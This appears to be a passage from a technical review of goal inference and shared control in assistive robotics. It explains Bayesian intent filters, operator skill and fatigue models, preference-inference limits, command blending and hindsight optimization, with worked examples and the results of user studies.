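Before testing the filter, Jain checked how hard the problem is for people. Twelve observers watched a robot arm replay 30 movements in which an expert had steered it toward one of two to four objects. For each movement, they named the target or said they weren't sure. They were right more often than wrong but were often unsure, and they did worse when the expert had switched targets partway.

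In the main study, 24 uninjured people and six people with spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy steered the arm through fetching, pouring and placing tasks. Half used a three-axis joystick and half used a sip-and-puff device, which turns breaths into a one-dimensional signal. When the robot used the filter to help, people finished significantly faster and switched control modes less often than when steering alone. Everyone did the unassisted trials first, though, so practice could explain some of the improvement. For the uninjured participants, the two-cue filter did better than a distance-only version on both devices.

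A β fitted to the participant also predicted their goals significantly better than values fitted to other participants. Among the six people with impairments, the filter often performed worse with the joystick than with the sip-and-puff device, even though the joystick carries more information. Jain suggests that limited hand movement or tremor made the joystick signal noisier. With three people per device, this is only a hint that the quality of the evidence about a person's goal can depend as much on how well they control the device as on the device itself.

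### When the true goal is missing

Every method so far needs the true goal to be on the list. When it isn't, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals, which is how the robot came to expect the right bottle when the partner wanted the cup. Zurek and colleagues found the same failure on a simulated arm. They replayed an ideal movement toward a goal missing from the robot's list, and the robot's belief in one of the known goals quickly went to 1, which would have left the person with no control if the robot had taken control in proportion to its belief.

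The remedy in Zurek and colleagues is to estimate β for each known goal instead of fixing it in advance. After t steps with k-dimensional commands, the estimate that best fits the movement is:

β̂ = t × k / (2 × excess cost)

A high β̂ means the goal explains the movement well. The robot gives the person's command a weight of 1/β̂, up to a maximum of 1, and gives the rest to its own plan for the most likely goal. After 10 steps with three-dimensional commands, an excess cost of 5 gives β̂ = 3, so the person has a third of the control. An excess cost of 50 gives β̂ = 0.3, so the person has full control. The published version adds a constant to the excess cost to keep β̂ from growing very large when someone moves almost perfectly. If β̂ is low for every known goal, the robot treats its list of goals as incomplete and can ask for demonstrations of the new task.

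Eleven people, most with a technical background, tested the method with a simulated arm and a keyboard. For known goals, it helped about as much as an older method that assumed β = 1. For unknown goals, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with the older method, which sometimes pulled the arm to a known goal and stopped them from pouring out a cup. They did about as well as with no assistance, so the immediate benefit for unknown goals is that the robot doesn't interfere. After five demonstrations of each new task, assistance did reduce effort, but it did not make the simpler reaching task more accurate.

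The weak point, as Zurek and colleagues acknowledge, is that a very noisy operator pursuing a known goal can look like someone pursuing a new one. A person could lose the robot's help because of a strong tremor, so the agent also needs some estimate of the person's skill. The agent would make the opposite error, mistaking a new goal for a known one, if the new goal lay on the way to it. If the partner wants a cup directly in front of the left bottle, their movement looks exactly like a reach for the bottle until they stop.

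*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) does not need a list of possible goals. The robot stores the person's commands each time they use the arm and learns to imitate them. People repeat everyday tasks such as opening the fridge, so the robot can recognize a task it has seen before and take over part of it. A second learned component checks whether the current movement resembles the stored data, and returns control to the person if it doesn't. In three user studies, including a pilot with one disabled user, the method matched existing approaches on known tasks and did better on new ones. The person has to do each new task unaided at first, but never has to stop to teach the robot. Since the robot copies how the person moves, it may also learn detours that they make only because the arm is hard to steer.

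### Candidates from the camera

A robot with a camera can build its own list of possible goals when it arrives at a scene. *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (2025) introduced GUIDER, a two-phase system for mobile robots with arms. While the person drives the base, GUIDER estimates which area they are heading for. When they arrive, it finds objects in the camera image, checks whether the gripper could grasp them, and estimates which one the person wants.

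The candidates' probabilities then change as the hand moves. Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDER 2.0*, give the rule:

p_new = p_old + Δt × (G − D)

Δt is the time since the last update. The growth term G is larger for nearby objects, and the decay term D is larger for distant ones. Both also depend on the hand's speed and whether it is approaching the object. With the published settings, an object that the hand is slowly approaching starts to gain probability when the hand is about 22 cm away. GUIDER doesn't rescale the probabilities to add up to one, so all of them can be low at once. This allows for the possibility that the person wants none of the candidates, which the standard loop rules out.

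Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) tested the second phase of GUIDER on recordings from a real arm. One operator, watching only through cameras, made tea, fetched medicine and packed belongings. The true target was among the candidates in all 20 grasping steps. On average, GUIDER identified the target after 3.7 seconds, 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it, and then ranked it first for 96.4% of the remaining time.

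Part of that long lead is due to people grasping things slowly through a camera view. In three of the 20 steps, GUIDER ranked the right object first at time zero, before the operator's movement could have given any evidence. One of those objects, a tea bag, then held first place only 67.4% of the time, so the early success was probably partly luck. Small, similar objects close together were the hardest case. GUIDER needed almost five seconds to build its list of candidates, while each later update took about a seventh of a millisecond. Kenny and colleagues didn't have the robot act on the predictions, so the recordings can't show whether doing so would have helped the operator.

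The object someone reaches for often only partly identifies their goal. Someone picking up an apple may be about to put it on a plate or hand it to another person. Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Want*, therefore predict both the action under way ("pick up the apple") and the mission it serves ("put the apple on the plate"). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that takes images and text, on 5,500 recorded robot episodes. The model receives four images from each camera and a list of completed actions, and writes both descriptions in ordinary language.

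On 550 other episodes, the fine-tuned model's predicted missions had an average similarity of 0.82 to the correct descriptions, where 1 means identical in meaning. The best untuned model scored 0.56. The fine-tuned model still scored 0.72 for missions when neither the action nor the mission label had appeared in the training data. Some of its lead probably comes from learning the dataset's wording. It also scored 0.79 when it was given only the images from the start of the action, so most of its performance came from the scene and the list of earlier actions, and relatively little from the movement itself.

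Jia and colleagues then used the predictions on a real arm. The operator started a task by hand, the model proposed a mission, and if the operator approved it, a separate control program took over. Over five tasks with five trials each, the model required 34.6% less manual steering than GPT-4o in the same set-up and 39.8% less than GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither GPT model produced a usable mission for sweeping up trash. The control program moved more slowly than a skilled operator, so less steering did not always make the task faster. Unlike the Bayesian filters, the model gives no calibrated confidence with its prediction, so the operator's approval is an important safeguard.

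### Goals that change midway

People sometimes change their minds because of what the agent does, and sometimes for their own reasons. Suppose the partner pushes left ten times and then decides on the right bottle. The earlier likelihoods still apply, and people push right 60% of the time if they want the right bottle and 10% of the time if they want the left. If the robot's model treats goals as fixed, it needs six pushes to the right before it rates the right bottle as more likely.

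Jain assumed a 0.1 chance that the person's goal changes at each update. One push to the right then lowers the belief in "left" from 0.94 to 0.49, and a second lowers it to 0.14. But repeated left pushes can't raise the belief above about 0.94, and one accidental push to the right leaves the robot undecided. In Jain's main study, a method that assumed a single goal and scored the whole path so far predicted best when people kept to one goal, but it could not recover when they switched. The two-cue filter did best after a switch.

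GUIDER 2.0 revises its earlier belief about the goal more quickly only when the person seems to be redirecting the robot. A small neural network uses the last three seconds of motion to estimate whether the target has just changed. As evidence for a change grows, the probability of the previously favored target can fall faster, and the probabilities of objects that fit the new motion rise faster. Contreras and colleagues trained the network on 175,000 simulated movements in which a language model chose the new targets. On test data, it detected 96.9% of changes in where the person was driving and 99.11% of changes in what they were reaching for, within half a second.

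The new version of GUIDER improved on the original mainly in timing. It ended on the right object in all 100 trials, compared with 99 for the original. In 20 recordings from a real arm, the new version settled on the right grasp earlier in 65% of cases, and 1.73 seconds earlier on average across all 20.

In tasks with many steps, the agent also has to decide which earlier actions are still relevant to the partner's current goal. Someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad and now wants a stew doesn't need to chop them again. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, point out that filters relying on short histories can't take such earlier work into account. Their robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to one plan. If the person then picks up chocolate and no subset fits a known recipe any longer, the robot infers that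 the goal has changed. It rebuilds the subsets by dropping the most specialized actions first, since steps shared by many recipes are more likely to remain useful.

With up to 30 recipes, this method identified the new goal faster than the three others Ghose and colleagues tried, including a recursive Bayesian filter. It can't detect a change of goal while the new actions still fit the old recipe. It also assumes the robot has a complete list of possible goals, so a person cooking a recipe that isn't on the list would look like someone who had changed their mind.

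### What a description of a goal should contain

For a robot arm, "the left bottle" is often enough. Delegated work on a computer needs a fuller description, because an agent can complete the stated task and still defeat its purpose. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, propose storing each goal as the answers to seven questions. For the earlier example of deleting an old branch from a software project, an agent's record might look like this (the entries are invented):

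| Question | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| What | Remove the branch for the old payment page | Stated by the user |
| Who | The user is responsible for the clean-up | Inferred |
| Who else | A colleague may have unfinished work there | Inferred |
| When | Before Friday's release | Stated by the user |
| Where | The shared copy of the project | Inferred |
| Why | Make the release easier to check | Inferred |
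| How | Look for unfinished work, then delete the branch | Proposed by the agent |

"Why" links connect a goal to the broader goals it serves, and "how" links connect it to smaller ones, so a person's goals form a network. Molinaro and colleagues would also record whether the goal is active, completed or abandoned, how it has changed, and which parts came from the user. Recording which parts came from the user matters most for an agent that infers goals, since the agent should not start treating its own guess as an instruction just because the guess has been on file for a month.

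The proposal has no accompanying experiment, and the hard part is filling in the table reliably. Documents, messages and past actions show what someone has done, which may be a poor guide to what they want next. Asking people can also miss goals. Molinaro and colleagues cite 2008 research in which people often left out objectives they later recognized as important, and recommend that the system suggest goals for the user to edit and approve. Users would have to keep the record up to date and would need control over who sees it, because a manager could use it to monitor them.

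## Estimating the partner's skill, fatigue and knowledge of the agent

An agent can misread its partner's goal if it misjudges what the partner can do, or what the partner expects the agent to do. Suppose a person and a robot are filling a bag from a shopping list that only the person has seen, and the person never reaches for the cleaning fluid. It may not be on the list, or the person may be unable to pick it up, or may be leaving it for the robot. Failed attempts can also mislead the agent, because someone who knocks over a bottle while reaching for it probably didn't mean to.

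An invented example shows how large the error can be. The robot starts with even odds on two lists, one with the cleaner and one without. A person who needs the cleaner and can pick it up reaches for it on 60% of turns, while a person who doesn't need it never does. After three turns without a reach, a robot that assumes the person can pick up the cleaner gives the list with the cleaner a probability of 0.4³ / (0.4³ + 1), or about 0.06. A robot that began 90% sure that the person couldn't pick it up gives that list a probability of about 0.48, barely below the even odds it started with.

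### A drone operator who may be tired

Skill and fatigue are easier to estimate when the goal is already known. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) studies such a case, in which a drone must take a good photo at each of four waypoints while using as little fuel as possible. Before each step, the system gives control to a human operator or to the drone's software. The operator takes a good photo with probability 0.9 when alert and 0.3 when tired, and the software does so with probability 0.6.

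The system uses a MOMDP in which the drone's position and the waypoints already photographed are visible, but the operator's alertness is hidden. *Mixed observability MDPs for shared autonomy with uncertain human behaviour* (2021) had introduced this approach at a workshop the year before. The system infers alertness from the photos, so the designer doesn't need a sensor that monitors the operator.

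Let b be the system's belief that the operator is alert. If the operator takes the next photo, the chance that it is good is:

P(good photo) = 0.9b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.3 + 0.6b

This exceeds the software's 0.6 when b is above 0.5, so a system that looks only one step ahead should give the operator control above that point. Suppose the belief is 0.8 and the operator takes one photo. Bayes' rule gives:

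After a bad photo: b = 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

After a good photo: b = 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92

One bad photo is therefore enough to move control to the software. The system then has to allow for the chance that the operator became tired during the task:

P(alert operator becomes tired) = 1 − (1/2)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tasks after which an operator who started alert has even odds of being tired. With n = 7, the chance of becoming tired on each task is about 9.4%, which lowers 0.36 to 0.33 and 0.92 to 0.84. Even after a long run of good photos, the belief settles at about 0.86, because the operator could have just become tired.

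Under the one-step rule, an operator never regains control once the belief drops below 0.5, because in this model operators don't recover while the software flies and the system learns nothing about them during that time. This is a flaw because an alert operator takes a bad photo one time in ten, so the rule will sometimes exclude someone who is doing well. If the drone still needs several good photos, it can be worth giving the operator another turn at a belief slightly below 0.5, because the result shows whether they should continue. Costen and colleagues computed their policies with a version of POMCP, which accounts for such later benefits.

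They compared the system with two simpler ones over 2,000 simulated missions. One, from earlier work, assumed that the operator tires after a fixed number of tasks. The other let fatigue arrive at random, but estimated the operator's state from the fatigue model alone and ignored how the photos turned out. The belief-based system used the least fuel, but all three averaged roughly 520 to 550 units. Little fuel could be saved, because a permanently alert operator would need only about 0.4 repeat photos over the four waypoints and the software about 2.7. At 20 units per repeat, choosing the right operator could save at most about 44 units.

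The belief-based policy's advantage over the fixed schedule was larger when the assumed fatigue rate was wrong. Costen and colleagues tested policies built for n = 7 with simulated operators whose true n ranged from 1 to 13. When operators tired faster than expected, the fixed-schedule policy used much more fuel because it kept giving control to operators who were probably already tired. The belief-based policy stopped giving them control after a few bad photos, and its results stayed closer to what it would have achieved with the correct rate.

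The other test used the computer game Angry Birds, in which players fire birds from a catapult at pigs hidden in a structure. For each of five shots, the system chose between its own software and a simulated human player whose skill it didn't know. The simulated player was either a program that had won the game's AI competition in 2013 and 2014 or one that aimed at random pigs and ignored obstacles. An MDP that averaged the two skill levels did about as well as the MOMDP when nearly all players were skilled or nearly all were unskilled. When 25%, 50% or 75% were skilled, the MOMDP hit more pigs, because a missed easy shot could change who took the next one. Its score didn't change significantly when it started from even odds that the player was skilled but the true mix was different.

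No people took part in either test. The drone system always had the correct success rates for alert and tired operators, even when its fatigue rate was wrong. In practice, a designer would have to measure those success rates, perhaps separately for each operator.

### Separating an attempt from its result

When the goal is hidden too, the agent needs to distinguish what the partner tried to do from what happened. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, built this distinction into a model they call the TICC-POMDP (Trust-Intent-Capability-Calibration POMDP). It splits the effect of each action a into two possible outcomes:

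P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a succeeds) × P(success | a) + P(s′ | s, a fails) × P(failure | a)

The terms that depend on s′ describe how the world works, which both parties know. The other terms describe the ability of whoever is acting, so a designer can keep the model of the world and replace only the ability terms when a new partner arrives.

The robot estimates the partner's ability by counting:

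P(success | a) = successes / (successes + failures)

The counts start with imaginary attempts that represent the robot's initial estimate. If it starts with nine successes and one failure for picking up the cleaner, and then sees three real failures, its estimate falls from 0.90 to 9/13, or about 0.69. Because the counts are part of the state, the robot can plan around what it will learn from future attempts. The counts carry over from one shopping trip to the next, but the goal starts afresh each time.

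A second set of counts represents what the partner believes about the robot's abilities. Lee and colleagues assume that the partner updates this belief in the same way, by watching the robot succeed and fail. The robot knows its own abilities, so it can calculate how wrong the partner is likely to be, and it receives a reward for making the partner's belief more accurate. If the partner thinks the robot succeeds with probability p and the true probability is q, the reward depends on how much the two distributions overlap:

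Overlap = min(p, q) + min(1 − p, 1 − q)

For example, if the robot can't pick up sweets and the partner thinks it succeeds 70% of the time, the overlap is 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. The overlap reaches 1 when the partner knows the robot can't pick them up. The robot can show this by hovering over the sweets without picking them up, and the partner can make a similar gesture. Such gestures use a turn, and much of their benefit comes in later rounds, so a robot rewarded only for the current task would have little reason to make them.

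Lee and colleagues tested the model with 28 people and a real Fetch robot, which has one arm on a mobile base. Each person shopped from a table with the robot for five rounds. The person was not allowed to pick up the cleaner, and the robot could not pick up the sweets. Half the yellow cups had a fault visible only under ultraviolet light, so the person had a 50% chance of picking a good one, while the robot had an 80% chance. The person and the robot each had six turns per round, and the lists had eight or nine items, so neither could finish alone. Half the participants worked with the TICC-POMDP robot and half with one that inferred the goal but did not model anyone's abilities.

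The researchers excluded four participants who said the robot was worse than they were at picking up the cleaner, even though participants couldn't pick it up at all. Among the remaining 24, average task reward over the last three rounds was significantly higher with the TICC-POMDP robot (p = 0.002). Of those rounds, only round 4 showed a significant difference on its own (p = 0.009). Reward was also higher in round 3 (p = 0.124) and round 5 (p = 0.103), but not significantly. Participants' beliefs about the robot's abilities also became more accurate over the rounds.

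This is moderately good evidence that the full system helps, but the study can't show which part helped, because the comparison robot lacked both the estimate of the person's ability and the reward for teaching. Excluding participants who held a wrong belief about the robot at the end could also favor one group, because those beliefs were one of the outcomes the study measured. People who worked with the TICC-POMDP robot reported more trust in it (p = 0.037), but the other three survey questions showed no significant difference. The trust result would not be significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that Lee and colleagues applied to the task rewards.

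### Learning about one operator through several robots

If the robot keeps separate counts for each action, it can't use twenty attempts at picking up cups to predict how well the person will handle bottles. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) connects tasks through a hidden skill θ between 0 and 1. The operator's chance of success might be 0.1 + 0.9θ on one task and 0.4 + 0.3θ on another, so a result on either task changes the prediction for both.

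Several robots share this estimate and bid for the operator's help. Each robot's bid is the reward it expects with the operator in control minus the reward it expects on its own. The operator helps the robot with the highest positive bid, and every robot then updates its belief based on the operator's result.

A robot that considers only its own tasks will undervalue what the others could learn from its turn with the operator. The system therefore adds a bonus for the expected fall in the variance of θ, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is:

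New reward = (1 − α) × task reward + α × expected fall in variance

The bonus depends heavily on the task. If every value of θ is equally likely at the start, the operator has a 55% chance of success on both example tasks. But one attempt at the first lowers the variance by about 0.023 on average, compared with 0.0025 for the second. The robots learn roughly nine times as much about the operator from the first task because success on it depends more on skill.

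In a simulation with two robots and ten tasks each, the bidding system earned about as much as a planner that considered both robots together, as long as α was between 0.4 and 0.6. It took 2 minutes per decision, while the joint planner took 10.5 minutes, which rose to about 193 minutes with a third robot. Costen and colleagues then simulated four robots driving through a city, where the operator could rescue robots that got stuck. The average reward per robot was −132, compared with −200 for an earlier method that assumes the operator's success rates are known.

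Unlike the drone model, the later system keeps θ fixed and assumes the operator never tires. This limitation matters more when one person helps several robots and may rarely get a break. The 2024 paper leaves changes in operator performance to future work.

### Mistaken beliefs about the controls, the world and the robot

People can also perform badly because they misunderstand how the controls work. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumed that such a person acts sensibly given what they believe. Its 12 participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Participants crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity.

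The method scores possible versions of the game's physics with the noisy-rational formula and picks the one under which the players' actions would have made the most sense. The version it picked ran slower than the real game. The software then worked out where a player expected each command to take the craft and fired whichever thrusters would take it there. With this help, people landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

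Estimating a person's beliefs about where things are requires different evidence, mainly a record of what the person has been able to see. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) adds the person's knowledge to the state of a POMDP for a cooking task, so the robot can choose actions that update this knowledge and so change what the person does next. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), Kolb, Garg and colleagues used a robot's observations to estimate a teammate's beliefs about a household, in simulation and on physical hardware.

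*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a table that records where each object is and, separately, where each person thinks it is. In one example, David doesn't know that his apple is in the refrigerator. The robot waits until this stops David from finding the apple, then fetches it. In simulated homes, the system stepped in at the right time in 35.7% of the episodes that called for help, compared with 10.6% for GPT-5.4 connected directly to the simulator. Both almost never intervened when nobody needed help. The system completed 14.4% of tasks with the table and none without it. Some of that drop is probably because the rest of the system takes its input from the table, but the system still clearly made real use of the separate record of beliefs.

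A partner's questions can reveal what they believe about the robot. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system for a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with the objects the robot knows, the objects it has located and the actions open to it. This identifies one of four kinds of mismatch:

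| | In general | In the current scene |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The user thinks the robot can recognize a pineapple, but it has no record of pineapples | The user thinks the robot has located the purple mug, but it hasn't |
| Actions | The user thinks the robot can cut an apple, but it has no training for this | The user thinks the robot can pour now, but it has no record of holding the bottle |

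The robot, rather than the user, may be wrong. If it explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it's closed, and the robot changes its record. In simulation tests, the robot's explanations were correct every time an object was missing. When a condition for an action was unmet, they were correct 78.8% of the time, and 92.4% after Besch and colleagues added a glossary for odd labels such as a kitchen cabinet's product name. The same language model did considerably worse when it had the camera image but not the robot's records. However, the method can't find a mistaken belief until the user asks about something, and it hasn't yet been tested in a user study.

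### When several explanations fit the same behavior

All these methods try to infer hidden causes from behavior, but different causes can produce the same behavior. Suppose a robot sees only which items end up in the bag, and its partner adds a bottle on 40% of turns. The partner might try every turn and succeed 40% of the time, or try on half the turns and succeed 80% of the time. Both explanations predict the same frequency, so the robot can't tell them apart however many turns it watches. It could if it also saw the attempts, which is why Lee and colleagues require the robot to observe both the action and its outcome.

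Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function that represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behavior and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The behavior, or policy, is:

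π = p(R)

For any behavior π and any reward function R, some planner p makes this equation true, because p can produce π whatever the person wants. So even an agent that knew what its partner would do in every possible situation couldn't work out what they wanted from that knowledge alone. A partner who pushes left may want the left bottle and be good at getting it, or want the right one and be consistently bad at getting it.

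A natural reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, in any reasonable programming language. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. For example, the person might want nothing and just happen to act this way, or might want exactly whatever they do at each moment. And for every sensible pair (p, R) there is a reversed pair (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want. It explains the behavior equally well and is about equally simple. (The further claim that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones is an argument, not a proof.)

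Inference is still possible despite this result, but a designer has to add assumptions about people that behavior alone can't confirm. For the drone, Costen and colleagues assume that the operator is trying to take good photos and that the success rates are right. Lee and colleagues assume that the partner acts consistently toward the items on the list. These assumptions are mild in a laboratory where researchers assign the goals, but less safe at home, where someone may change their mind or lose interest.

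Reddy and colleagues needed to infer a player's beliefs about the controls from their actions. If the player has only tried to reach one target, their actions perfectly fit a model in which they believe every button leads there. Watching the same person work toward several known goals solves this, because a single set of beliefs then has to explain their actions for every goal. It also helps to assume that those beliefs are fairly close to the truth. In simulation, the estimates improved as the number of known goals increased. An alternative method that tried to learn the goals and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

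In everyday use, the agent usually has to separate only a few plausible explanations, and the designer can choose observations for which they predict different things. For the person who never reaches for the cleaning fluid, these might be:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The cleaner isn't on the list | The person puts it back when the robot adds it to the bag |
| The person can't pick it up | In a practice round with the cleaner on the list, they try and fail |
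| The person expects the robot to get it | They reach for it after the robot shows that it can't pick it up |

Telling fatigue from lack of skill requires a different test, because a tired expert and a rested beginner can take the same run of bad photos. The expert should improve after a break, but the beginner probably won't. A drone system that used this test would need a model in which operators can recover from fatigue. Asking the operator would often be quicker, although people can misjudge their own skill and can't report mistaken beliefs they don't know they have.

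## Helping before the goal is certain

People often reveal their goal only near the end of a movement, after doing most of the work. To help earlier, an agent has to act while several goals are still plausible. It can pick one goal and assist with it, mix the person's command with its own, or choose an action that is good on average across all the goals.

### Predicting one goal, then assisting

In predict-then-act, the agent updates its belief until one goal passes a confidence threshold, then assists as if that goal were certain. Until then, the person works alone. With the two bottles and the earlier push frequencies, a robot with a threshold of 0.9 would do nothing for the first two pushes to the left. With a threshold of 0.7, it would start after one push but head for the wrong bottle about 27% of the time.

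This method works well when there are few goals and they lie in different directions. On a crowded table, the belief may stay below any sensible threshold until the hand has almost arrived. The method also misses help that doesn't depend on which goal is right. If both bottles are at the far side of the table, the robot could move the arm forward before the first push.

### Averaging two commands

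Command blending lets both parties influence the movement at the same time. The usual version is a weighted average, which Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, writes as:

u = K_h u_h + K_R u_R, with K_h + K_R = 1

Here u_h is the person's command and u_R is the command the software would give on its own. Designers often raise the software's weight, K_R, as the estimate of the person's goal becomes more certain.

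The average of two safe commands can be unsafe. Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a pillar. The person steers left at 0.5 meters per second and the software steers right at the same speed, and either command alone would clear the pillar. With equal weights, the sideways movements cancel and the wheelchair drives straight into it. Setting K_R to 0.9 gives a safe 0.4 meters per second to the right, but overrides a person who had made a good choice. Setting K_h to 0.9 is also safe, but gives the person almost no help.

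Trautman shows that blending is the right answer in a probabilistic model of shared control if the person's intended path and the robot's plan each have a distribution with a single peak. The weights then follow from the model:

K_h = σ / (σ + γ)

K_R = γ / (σ + γ)

The person gets more weight when the variance σ is large, which happens when many paths are nearly as good as the robot's favorite. The parameter γ sets how far the robot may stray from the person's command. A pillar that can be passed on either side produces two peaks, and the average can fall between them, where neither party wanted to go. With more than one peak, blending is generally no longer optimal, although it still does well if the person and the robot favor the same peak.

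Blending can also count the person's commands twice, first when the software uses them to guess the goal and again when it averages them with its own plan. Trautman's alternative is to keep several possible paths and search for one that is safe, efficient and close to what the person seems to want. At the pillar, this would usually find the path on the person's side. The 2015 paper reports no experiments, but later researchers have applied the approach to wheelchairs, according to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), which presents a method for shared control of navigation.

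### Minimizing expected cost-to-go

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, use the whole belief to choose each action. Their robot minimizes expected cost-to-go, the total cost it expects from now until the task is finished. Let V_g(x) be the lowest possible cost-to-go from visible state x if the robot knew the goal was g. The robot doesn't know the goal, so it really needs a single policy π that does well on average:

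V*(b) = min over π of Σ b(g) V_g^π(x), summing over g

Here V_g^π(x) is the cost-to-go under policy π when the goal is g. The policy has to account for everything the robot might later learn about the goal, which makes the exact problem intractable for an arm that moves continuously. Hindsight optimization, also called QMDP, swaps the minimum and the sum:

V_HS(b) = Σ b(g) min over π of V_g^π(x) = Σ b(g) V_g(x)

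After the swap, the robot can use a different policy for each goal, as if it will learn the goal before it has to commit. This freedom cannot raise the cost, so V_HS(b) is never higher than V*(b). The calculation is also much easier because it breaks the problem into ordinary MDPs with known goals.

To choose its next action, the robot uses Q_g(x, u, a), the cost-to-go if the person gives command u, the robot takes action a, and the robot then acts optimally for goal g. It averages these values over its belief and picks the action with the lowest result:

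Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

Suppose both bottles are ahead of the arm, one to each side, and the costs are as follows (the figures are invented):

| Move | Cost-to-go if the left bottle is the goal | Cost-to-go if the right bottle is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 9 | 9 |
| Left | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Right | 10.5 | 8.5 |

If b is the belief in "left", moving left has an expected cost of 8.5b + 10.5(1 − b), or 10.5 − 2b. This is below 9 only when b is greater than 0.75. The robot therefore moves forward at even odds and moves left once it is more than 75% sure. A predict-then-act robot with a threshold of 0.9 would still be waiting at that point.

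How much the robot can do early depends on where the goals are. If the hand is directly between the two bottles, no movement brings it closer to both, and the robot's help grows with its confidence, much as in blending. The pillar is less of a problem than it is for blending, because the method evaluates the movement that will actually happen and heavily penalizes a collision whichever goal the person has.

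The original system didn't test that advantage, because its cost function depended only on distance and ignored obstacles. The cost of each step was constant far from a target and decreased close to it. Far from the targets, the robot therefore moved toward every goal in proportion to that goal's probability. Close to a likely target, it helped less so that the person could make the final adjustments. If an object had several good grasps, the robot used the one with the lowest cost to calculate V_g. It inferred the goal only from the person's commands, because if it had also used the arm's movement, its own motion toward the left bottle would have increased the probability it assigned to that bottle.

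### Grasping, feeding and gift-wrapping

In the first user study, 10 people with robotics experience used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with a method that predicted one goal and blended its commands with the person's. People finished significantly faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

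Even so, participants leaned toward blending, averaging 2.90 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization). With 10 people, the difference from a neutral 4 was not significant. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Some of those who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work and only corrected its direction. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's movements, perhaps because it was taking a different route from the one they intended.

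In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) added a harder task. They recruited 23 able-bodied people to use an assistive robot arm to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so people had to keep switching modes. Each participant was to make five attempts with each of four methods: no assistance, blending, hindsight optimization, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself. The researchers excluded one participant who hadn't understood the instructions.

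Blending helped for only 31% of the time. It took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold, while people using hindsight optimization finished the alignment in 18.5 seconds. The hardest part, turning the fork to point downward, came first. All three bites required it, so hindsight optimization could start helping immediately, and eight of the 22 participants never had to switch modes when using it. Hindsight optimization beat blending on success, time, mode switches and joystick movement. Blending was not significantly better than no assistance on the first three measures.

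The 31% is partly due to this version of blending measuring confidence by the distance from the hand to the nearest target. A better predictor might have started helping sooner, but it would still have had to tell apart three bites on one plate before turning the fork.

This time participants liked hindsight optimization significantly more than blending, although they felt less in control. Full autonomy was faster still, but people complained that they couldn't choose their food. When the camera misjudged where a bite was, participants could sometimes correct the fork's position, but hindsight optimization made this harder because the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place.

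Javdani and colleagues think people gave up control more willingly in the feeding task because the robot spared them the tedious mode switches. That is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their participants, controls and robots.

For gift-wrapping, the person and the robot had different jobs. The person tied a ribbon around each of four boxes, while a two-armed robot called HERB stamped them, and the two couldn't easily work on the same box at once. For each box the person might want, the robot's cost was that of reaching the cheapest other box. It therefore moved toward boxes the person was unlikely to choose. Of 28 people recruited, the analysis includes 26:

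| Robot's method | Robot's average time | Average time for the whole task | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp in a random fixed order | 46.4 s | 58.6 s | 12 of 26 |
| Predict the person's box, then commit to another | 56.7 s | 60.6 s | 8 of 26 |
| Hindsight optimization | 64.6 s | 65.9 s | 0 of 26 |

Hindsight optimization avoided collisions because it kept adjusting as the person moved, whereas the predict-then-act robot committed to a box once it was 50% sure. The constant replanning also made it the slowest method, though people spent less time waiting for the robot than with the fixed order (0.46 seconds compared with 1.62). Their ratings were lower when a collision had occurred, but otherwise didn't differ significantly between methods. For a robot that works near people's hands, avoiding collisions seems worth five extra seconds.

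### Why hindsight optimization doesn't ask

Hindsight optimization assumes that the robot will know the goal after its next step, so it assigns no extra value to actions that help reveal the goal.

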